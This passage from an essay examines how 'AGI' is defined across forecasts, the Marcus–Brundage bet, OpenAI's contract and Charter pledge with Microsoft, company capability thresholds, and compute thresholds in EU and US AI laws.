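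Forecasts also use the names for advanced AI inconsistently. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats Top-Expert-Dominating AI as superintelligence. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses "AGI" for nearly the same thing, a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The definition in that report's main text requires only the 90th percentile.

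The AI Futures Project also describes its milestone in two ways. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes Top-Expert-Dominating AI both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work. A machine might be able to automate all white-collar work without being better than top experts, since most white-collar workers aren't top experts.

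However, using separate milestones instead of the single term "AGI" does make it easier to see where forecasters disagree. Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, largely thanks to AI. Tadepalli replies that this is evidence only about automating AI research, not about whether automated researchers would soon produce an AI that beats experts in every field. The automated researchers might lack data from outside AI research, for example. He can therefore accept the evidence for the first milestone and still doubt the second.

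### Small print about dates

The median forecast of 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point in about 2057. This is approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without explaining that it is conditional, so a hurried reader could easily be misled.

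The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional too, since the group assumes that nobody will deliberately slow AI down much. The group recommends such a slowdown, so if governments took its advice, a late arrival wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

The date in a forecast can also be a most likely year, a median or an average. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note explaining this in November 2025, after people had misunderstood it. Manifold's copy of the general question has shown an "expected" year of 2036, which is an average. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to come in 2028, 2030 or 2060. The median is 2030, but the average is 2039 because 2060 pulls it up. This may explain part of the difference between Manifold and Metaculus,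 though Manifold's market also had far fewer participants.

### How two people can agree and still give different odds

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, consider two definitions of AGI. The narrow one requires a system that can do most office tasks. The demanding one also requires it to learn a new profession as quickly as a person does. Ana and Ben both think there is an 80% chance that a system will meet the narrow definition by 2030 and a 15% chance that one will meet the demanding definition by then.

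Then a journalist asks them how likely "AGI by 2030" is. Ana thinks people nearly always mean the narrow definition and gives it a weight of 0.9. Ben gives it 0.2.

Ana: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 15% = 73.5%

Ben: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%

Ana and Ben agree about everything that will happen to AI by 2030, but the newspaper reports that experts are deeply divided over its future.

With any number of definitions, the formula is

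P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the chance that AI meets one definition, each w is the weight that the forecaster gives to that definition, and the weights add up to 1.

Any system that meets the demanding definition also meets the narrow one. So in 15% of possible futures AI meets both, and Ana and Ben agree that AGI has arrived. In 20% it meets neither, and they agree that it hasn't. In the other 65% it meets only the narrow one, and they may disagree about whether to call it AGI. Their whole 45.5-point gap comes from those futures, since their weights differ by 0.7, and 0.7 × 65% = 45.5%.

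Forecasters usually disagree about both facts and definitions, and the gap between two people's forecasts can be divided into a factual part and a definitional part. For each definition, the factual part is the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the average weight they give that definition. The definitional part is the difference between their weights multiplied by their average probability. Adding both parts over all the definitions gives the whole gap.

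If Ben thought the chances were 60% and 10%, for example, his headline forecast would be 20%, which is 53.5 points below Ana's. About 13 points of that gap would come from disagreement about the facts and about 40 from disagreement about what "AGI" means. A newspaper could find this out only by asking both for their separate forecasts.

The meaning of the weights depends on how the question will be settled. If a judge will rule on whether AGI has arrived, Ana's 0.9 can be her estimate that the judge will use the narrow definition, and her 73.5% is a forecast of the ruling. If nobody will rule, her 0.9 only expresses how she likes to use the word. Her 73.5% is then not the probability of any event, so nobody can grade it.

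Even with a judge, the weights may change as the technology does. People sometimes adopt a more demanding definition after a machine meets the old one. If Ana expected this, she might think the judge had only a 50% chance of choosing the narrow definition if AI had met it but not the demanding one. Her forecast would fall to 15% + 0.5 × 65% = 47.5%, without any change in what she expects AI to do.

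### Checklists, and a bet

A fixed checklist, such as the ones on Metaculus, stops the judge from choosing a definition after the forecasts are made. When a checklist fails, it is usually because its items have gone out of date or because a single odd item decides the result. Users often respond by writing a new question with better criteria, but then forecasts from different years are about different things.

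The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage combines a checklist with judges. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks. An AI would have to

- follow a new film, including its twists and jokes;
- do the same for a novel;
- write accurate biographies and obituaries;
- learn almost any new video game within hours;
- write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases;
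- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code;
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer;
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar;
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

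At these stakes, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000). He accepted them to show how confident he was. But in early 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was a 17% chance that he would win, based on 54 forecasters.

The list mixes two standards, because Marcus took the tasks from two essays, one about AGI and another about matching leading humans. Brundage can miss only two of the ten tasks, so he needs at least one of the three that involve a major prize. A reader commented under the announcement that those three require substantially more than AGI, and another replied that the book and the screenplay might be feasible. Neither could check, because "Pulitzer-caliber" is a matter of taste. Even if AI did the other seven tasks perfectly, the result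 could depend on what the judges think of a novel.

Marcus (2022) offered an easier test when he challenged Elon Musk to a $100,000 bet. He said that an AI should clear at least three of five benchmarks, including understanding films and novels, before anyone called it AGI. When Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance, they also gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements, apparently those on the earlier list, would come before 2030. The later deadline explains some of the difference, but the harder tasks and higher pass mark in the Brundage bet must explain much of it too. Either number could have been quoted as the forecast for "Gary Marcus's test for AGI".

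The bet is still better than most public arguments about AGI, because both men have to accept a result on a fixed date. The loser will have to pay even if he still believes he was right about AI.

### Asking a panel

A panel of experts can judge systems that nobody foresaw when writing the question. The Forecasting Research Institute uses one for AGI, and asks whether more than half of its panelists will agree that a system meets the definition. Forecasters therefore know whose judgement counts, but they have to predict the panel's decision as well as the technology. If the panelists were slow to accept that AI could beat professionals in *every* occupation, the official date would come years after most people had noticed the change.

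The panel that decides whether AGI exists can also be a single person. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave about 1% for 2030. Around the same time, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI by 2028, and the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. These were different people, so wording can't explain the whole difference, but a checklist might easily be met before a careful philosopher would affirm that AGI existed.

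People may not trust the experts either. Manifold's market on weak AGI by 2025 depended on agreement among "industry experts", and one user refused to bet because he thought such experts were biased. He wanted a scientific test instead, which would prevent the judges' interests from affecting the result but bring back the problems of a checklist.

A more technical mistake is to confuse a share of votes with a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticises an earlier question in which panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute had reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose a hundred people will look out of the window tomorrow and say whether it is raining. A forecaster who thinks there is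 a 30% chance of rain expects nearly all of them or nearly none to say yes, rather than 30. The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

### Using several definitions at once

Forecasters could also give a separate date for each of several definitions of AGI, much as V-Dem publishes separate indices for different conceptions of democracy. Had they done this, Ana and Ben would have given identical answers, and the newspaper would have had no disagreement to report.

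Averaging forecasts based on different definitions of AGI requires weights, and whoever chooses them settles the dispute over what AGI means without saying so. Equal weights don't help much. If an editor includes three definitions about office work and one about learning, office work gets three-quarters of the total merely because more people have written definitions of it. A reader who cares about learning should use the forecast for that definition instead of the average.

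Separate forecasts also reveal mistakes. If the same people gave 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, they would probably notice that something was wrong. In the 2023 survey, different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

### Asking about consequences

Most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know about something else, such as their job. Forecasters can ask about that directly, and those questions can be resolved without agreeing on what intelligence is. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 70% chance that the two largest AI companies would together have annual revenue above $1 trillion in 2030. They gave only a 6% chance that employment in American finance and professional services would fall by more than 1% in any single month before then. About ten people had answered each question, so the figures don't deserve much trust.

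These questions can mislead because the consequence can have causes other than AI. A banking crisis, for example, could reduce employment in finance. The threshold can also exclude the losses people worry about. If employment fell by 0.9% every month for a year, about a tenth of the jobs would disappear and the answer would still be no. A question about the total fall over two years would be better.

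The organisers of the 2022 tournament avoided one such problem by asking whether world output in any year would exceed 115% of its highest level in any previous year. If they had compared each year only with the one before, a strong recovery from a severe recession might have counted.

Consequences also come late, so somebody who wants a warning before jobs disappear needs to ask about abilities, preferably narrow ones. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that an AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the experts learned within weeks that their forecasts were probably too low.

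Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of such forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, by a small margin. This is a reason to be wary of the late dates that forecasters give for AGI, although underestimating next year's models doesn't prove that someone is also underestimating progress by 2050.

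It is hard to know which narrow ability matters. The AI Futures Project used to predict its *Automated Coder*, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from the length of the tasks that AI could complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what task length corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite length does. They now also look at how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn. Even an accurate forecast of task length can be of little use for predicting when programmers will lose their jobs to AI.

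### Questions that depend on other questions

Metaculus also has several questions about the world "five years after AGI". In the second half of 2026, forecasters expected about 40% of the American population to be employed five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% now. They also expected world output to grow by 7.4% a year and gave human extinction a 1% chance.

These questions are about the consequences of AGI, but the period each one covers starts only when a separate question resolves that AGI has arrived. Suppose that AI takes over most office work in 2028 and that no robot manages to assemble the model Ferrari until 2033. If the years are counted from general AI, which requires the robot assembly, "five years after AGI" means 2038, ten years after most of the disruption. Forecasters who expect the count to start in 2033 should give different answers from those who expect it to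 start in 2028, even if they agree about employment in every year.

The weak AGI question causes a similar problem. Metaculus users expected superintelligence to follow weak AGI by about 28 months. But if nobody runs the Atari test until 2030, superintelligence could arrive before the weak question resolves, and the correct number of months would be negative. Manifold's market on whether the general question is too weak can't resolve until the general question does, and then it depends on its creator's opinion of the system that met the criteria.

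The simplest fix is to use calendar dates. Forecasters can predict American employment in 2035 without agreeing on when AGI arrives. To estimate how much of the change in employment AI would cause, they can give one forecast for a world in which AI does half of all paid computer work by 2032 and another for a world in which it does a tenth. Someone would still have to measure AI's share of the work, and people would argue about that too, but the argument would be about work rather than the definition of AGI.

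## What happens when contracts and company pledges depend on AGI?

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI built AGI. In April 2026 the two companies replaced that condition with calendar dates. They had already revised the arrangement more than once, changing who could declare that OpenAI had built AGI and how much money depended on that declaration.

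### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but thought building a product would distract it from research. So OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to. The licences would help pay for building AGI but would not cover AGI itself.

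The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. The Charter's definition is instead about economically valuable work, so a system that outperformed most clerks, accountants and programmers might meet that definition years before it met the announcement's.

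OpenAI's board had the power to choose which definition of AGI applied. Fortune (2024) quotes a company document saying that the board determines when OpenAI has attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences don't cover such a system. The two companies had opposing interests in that decision, because declaring AGI would have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable technology from Microsoft. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls Microsoft's agreement to give up its rights at AGI "probably an easy concession to make at the time", before rapid progress made the definition matter more.

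There was also a principled reason to let the board decide. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and under its Charter its primary duty is to humanity. Someone who trusted the board to put that duty first would want the board to have the power to take AGI out of a commercial deal, even if investors objected.

### The $100 billion test

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report by The Information that AGI had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but only after meeting this condition, which protected Microsoft. The test was demanding because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

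*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information as reporting that the systems must have "the ability to generate" the $100 billion in profits. OpenAI therefore didn't need to have earned the money already. Somebody would have had to estimate how much a system could earn, which depends on prices, competitors and how quickly customers adopt it. Experts could reasonably disagree about that estimate, almost as much as they could about whether a system is intelligent.

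The figure may also have been rising. According to California Insider, a Microsoft memo from January 2023 that came up at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit gave the company a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. From 2025, the target would grow by 20% a year, plus inflation, until OpenAI met it. After four increases, it would be about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI test followed the investors' maximum returns, as The Information's account suggests, the threshold for AGI would also have risen by at least 20% a year, regardless of technical progress. This is an inference, because the contract wasn't public.

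The financial test also fitted the clause's original purpose badly. The columnist Matt Levine joked in 2023 that OpenAI would one day build a benign superintelligence, hand its investors a check for their capped return and say "bye". Under the reported test, OpenAI could do this only once its systems could earn investors that return. If OpenAI had built a system that was extremely capable but too dangerous to sell, it might never have met the condition, and Microsoft's licence would still have covered the system.

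It is unclear how much a declaration of AGI would have mattered. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, with or without a declaration. If that is right, calling a system AGI in 2027 would have changed less than most public accounts of the clause implied.

### A panel to check the answer

By 2025 the clause had become leverage in negotiations between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to people familiar with the matter cited by OODA Loop, OpenAI's executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm, and The Decoder relays a report that Microsoft withheld consent because it wanted the clause removed.

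In October, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to a compromise in which OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would use an impressive model as an excuse to declare AGI early, so Nolan (2025) calls the panel a win for Microsoft.

The new agreement also made less depend on the answer. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any AGI. But three things could still end early:

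- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer developers access to OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

A finding that AGI had been reached would still have been worth a lot to OpenAI, which was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters. For every $100 of OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft would have lost a $20 payment but recovered roughly $5.40 in shareholder value, since it owned about 27% of the company. It would have been about $14.60 worse off, so it had a strong interest in having someone check OpenAI's claim.

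This was a better design than the American coup clause, which let officials who wanted aid to continue avoid deciding whether a coup had occurred. OpenAI had the most to gain from a finding that AGI had been reached, so it had a reason to raise the question, but it couldn't settle it alone.

It was unclear how the panel would decide. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticizes the companies for publishing neither the panel's members nor its criteria. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that, in a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella didn't share a definition or a timeline. A panel of people who think like Agüera y Arcas could have verified AGI immediately, while a panel of people who think like Bach might have waited for a machine that learns as efficiently as a child.

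The contract did define AGI. On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could still declare AGI, the panel still had to agree, and each company had the same interest in the result as before. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the unchanged definition included the $100 billion test.

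By then, according to Reuters, Altman had already said in a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Yet the February statement said that the revenue payments were continuing as before. Evidently the podcast remark didn't count as a declaration, so Altman could announce AGI to the public without having to convince the panel.

### Replacing AGI with dates

In CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said OpenAI was no longer making new deals that end when AGI arrives, because AGI now seemed near. The company had been happy to include such a condition when AGI seemed far away.

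On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft also removed the AGI condition from their old deal. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published that day, OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft will stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) relays a report that the total is $38 billion. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after taking in $190 billion.

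| Terms | Who could say that AGI had arrived | What a yes gave OpenAI | What a no gave Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Freedom to keep AGI out of the licence | Continued access to technology that OpenAI licensed |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, once its systems could earn early investors about $100 billion | The same freedom, though perhaps not before 2030 | Continued access and time to earn its full return |
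| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | OpenAI, if the panel agreed | An end to exclusivity, revenue payments and access to research methods | More years of all three |
| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | No change in payments | No change in payments |

Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI condition was gone. The April announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's access to research methods, which had also depended on the panel. But Siegler quotes Brockman as saying in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, so the condition on research access has probably gone too.

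The April deal shows that two companies can stop arguing about AGI without agreeing about it. Nadella can still think that talk of AGI milestones is nonsense, and Altman can still think that AGI is close, without either opinion affecting a payment due in 2029. The analyst Dan Ives, quoted in Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026), thought the deal also cleared OpenAI's path to selling shares to the public and helped Microsoft become less dependent on OpenAI's technology.

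For the same reason, the deal is poor evidence that nobody can define AGI. A company that wants to sell shares would like predictable payments even if its contract defined AGI perfectly. The deal also does not show whether AGI had arrived by April.

More importantly, the 2019 clause was supposed to keep AGI out of a commercial licence, and dates don't do that. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, the licence will cover it for another three years, however powerful it is. The companies gave up that protection instead of finding a clearer way to provide it.

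Other industries use triggers that are clear but still related to the event people care about. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. A reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what one bond covered after a 2008 hurricane. Since then the market has moved toward publicly observable triggers, such as wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, the buyer of a biotech company may promise an extra payment if regulators approve a drug by a certain date. Unlike a calendar date alone, which doesn't measure anything about AI, these triggers are tied to the event itself. They can still misfire, since a storm can flatten a town while the wind at the nearest gauge stays below the limit.

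Part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI may still depend on AGI. During the negotiations, The Standard relayed a report that $35 billion would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public. GeekWire found in the published filings that Amazon must invest the money if there is a share sale or if another event occurs, but the definition of that event is blacked out. The obligation expires at the end of 2028. GeekWire thinks Altman's remark to CNBC suggests that the secret event isn't AGI. However, Altman only ruled out deals that end when AGI is reached, and an AGI condition here would instead trigger a payment. Brockman's remark in September is better evidence against such a condition, although the reporter took him to be talking about the Microsoft agreement.

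### A pledge to help a competitor

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the final stage of building AGI would become a race that left no time for safety. It planned to work out the details "in case-by-case agreements", but gave a "better-than-even chance of success" within two years as an example of when the pledge might apply. In a later post about planning for AGI, OpenAI cited this clause as one way it had given itself good incentives.

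The better-than-even example is the most precise part of the pledge, but people can read it in two ways. Suppose three companies each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. If "success" means building AGI, all three meet the condition. If it means building AGI *first*, at most one company can have a better-than-even chance, and in a close race perhaps none will. OpenAI wrote the pledge because it feared a close race, so under the second reading the pledge would fail when it was most needed.

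The odds also depend on what AGI means. Ana and Ben, the two imaginary forecasters, put the chance of AGI at 73.5% and 28% respectively, only because they used the word differently. If they were advising OpenAI about a competitor's chances, only Ana would say it was time to help the competitor.

Even if everyone agreed on the odds, OpenAI would have to judge whether its competitor had good values and was really ahead. The Charter doesn't say who at OpenAI would decide or by when, and it gives competitors and worried employees no way to ask for a ruling. OpenAI had a reason to raise the question under the Microsoft contract, because it would have gained by announcing AGI. But it would have to stop competing if it declared that the pledge's conditions were met, and it loses nothing by staying silent.

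An announcement of AGI could even prevent the pledge from ever taking effect. If Astra is AGI, as Brockman suggested it might be, no competitor can build AGI before OpenAI does.

It isn't clear whether the pledge still stands. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work in *Our principles*, and the pledge isn't among them. Instead, he expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. In June, OpenAI (2026) repeated that the five principles guide its work.

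But OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the Charter. The day after the principles appeared, Willison wrote that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019, and in September *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) still used the Charter's definition of AGI to describe the company's goal. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be open about "when, how, and why" its principles change. It should have said there if it had dropped the pledge, and could easily have repeated the pledge if it hadn't. Either way, a competitor would be unwise to rely on the pledge.

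Altman has a serious argument for a different approach. According to Euronews, he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this should hesitate to help the leading project finish first, even if its intentions are good. The new text is also broader than the pledge in that it could apply when no competitor is ahead and could involve several developers at once. But OpenAI wrote "we commit" in the Charter and "we expect" in the new text, which makes the cooperation a prediction that OpenAI could get wrong without breaking a promise.

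### Thresholds for particular abilities

AI companies have also tied promises to narrower criteria than AGI, such as the "Critical" cybersecurity rating that led OpenAI to restrict Astra. Three months after the model's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supported that rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026).

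A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people can attack safely. The institute had hardened this one and hadn't deliberately left a way in, yet both versions of Astra broke into it without help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

People can still argue about what the result means, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. An alert security team might have stopped them. But both sides can name a next test that would help settle the argument, which is the same test with the mistake fixed and some defenders added. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so a rerun should be easy to afford. By contrast, when Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, people who disagreed about AGI had no agreed next test.

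Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is harder to apply. Its safety policy counts the threshold as met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* compares recent improvement on well-specified tasks with improvement from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

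On November 10, five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so it didn't need to accept METR's account of what had already happened. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny helped prompt the disclosure but doesn't prove it, and a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks.

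The rule about expected progress has an advantage, because a company that had to wait until it could measure the speed-up might be months too late. But the rule also brings back the trouble with forecasts. METR could compare Anthropic's earlier report with internal data, but an outsider would find it much harder to show that a company privately expected more progress than it admitted. Although Anthropic's expectations led it to say yes early, another company could use its own to delay saying yes for just as long.

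Someone could also accept all of METR's numbers but still object that well-specified tasks are the easy part of research. Outsiders can't fully check the numbers, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed.

Narrower terms greatly reduce the dispute over meaning, and much of what remains is about evidence. Hardly anyone will argue that breaking into a network isn't *really* hacking, the way people argue that passing exams isn't really intelligence. They argue instead about the defenders, the period chosen for comparison and the redactions. This is an improvement because better tests and more access can narrow those arguments, although the company usually controls the access. People still have to decide which abilities deserve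 a threshold and how high to set it, because testing can't settle those questions.

Terms narrower than AGI can also be vague. *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. A pledge tied to that goal would have the same weakness as one tied to AGI, because the company could choose the standard after seeing what it had built.

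### Why leave a term open?

Microsoft and OpenAI had reason to put AGI in a contract. The clause helped OpenAI raise a billion dollars while keeping a promise about its mission, and demanding an exact definition might have prevented the deal.

Part of the clause's appeal came from the companies' different forecasts. Suppose the rights to AGI would be worth $10 billion, and OpenAI thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI during the contract, while Microsoft thinks there is a 5% chance. Microsoft would give up something it values at $0.5 billion, and OpenAI would keep something it values at $5 billion, so they could easily make a bargain. They could have made the same bargain with a precise definition of AGI, as long as their forecasts still differed.

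Vagueness also helps because it lets each side believe it would win a dispute over what "AGI" means. If each company puts its chance of winning at 80%, at least one is overconfident, but both will be more willing to sign in 2019. The same overconfidence makes the dispute worse in 2025, when far more money depends on it.

Postponing the dispute over what counts as AGI can still be sensible, because people will know more later. If the companies had written an exact test in 2019, they might have chosen something like the 2020 Metaculus criteria, which included a chatbot prize and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and then spent years arguing over whether a system had met them. The open clause worked as an agreement to renegotiate, which they did repeatedly, though the 2025 talks lasted nearly a year and reportedly caused considerable tension. Renegotiation worked only because each company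 had something the other wanted. Members of the public who relied on the original clause to keep AGI out of commercial hands had no part in the talks.

The father in Dworkin's example could tell his children to be fair without defining fairness because he trusted them to apply the idea honestly. An open term works well when the person who applies it has little to gain from either answer. OpenAI's board was a doubtful choice to apply the Microsoft clause, given the money involved. OpenAI was an even worse choice to apply the Charter's pledge, because it would have to apply an open standard against its own interests just when winning the race seemed most valuable.

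A contract or pledge can leave "AGI" undefined and still set an exact procedure for deciding when the term applies. For example, a company could ask an outside body to decide whether a competitor is close to AGI, let the competitor or the company's own employees raise the question, and promise to publish the answer within 60 days. The company could then no longer avoid the question by not raising it, though the outside body would still have to decide what "close" and "AGI" mean, and it might decide badly.

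## What should trigger legal duties for advanced AI?

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the argument over AGI by leaving the term out of their laws. Under the main laws in Europe and the United States, a company's duties depend on how much computation it used to train a model, and sometimes on how much money it earns. Officials can measure both without agreeing on what intelligence is.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as a model that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other products. This is close to what Agüera y Arcas means by AGI, because it requires breadth but not a high level of ability, so a mediocre chatbot qualifies. People could argue about "significant" and "competently", but borderline cases matter little because most providers of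 such models mainly have to supply documentation and respect copyright.

The Act puts heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers have to test for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate training computation as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would therefore need

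6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning broadly adaptable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The most extensive duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

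The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork they can't afford, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue would be exempt from California's most extensive duties, however capable its model was.

Computation is a better guide, since more of it has usually produced more capable models. But training computation doesn't reflect improvements made after training. For example, OpenAI raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing only the software around the model. A fixed threshold will also miss more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose developers could train an equally good model with a third as much computation each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the European threshold. Meanwhile, chips will become cheaper, so more unremarkable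 models will exceed the threshold.

The European drafters partly anticipated this. Crossing the computation threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company can argue that its model lacks them despite crossing the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has them. But because this test compares a model with its rivals, a model that can break into company networks might count as one of the most advanced this year and not next year, even though it would be just as good at breaking in.

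### Putting superintelligence in a statute

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. The bill therefore uses a compute threshold for the pause, but its permanent ban relies on a definition of superintelligence, a contested concept.

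According to Stan, a system counts as superintelligent if it can beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

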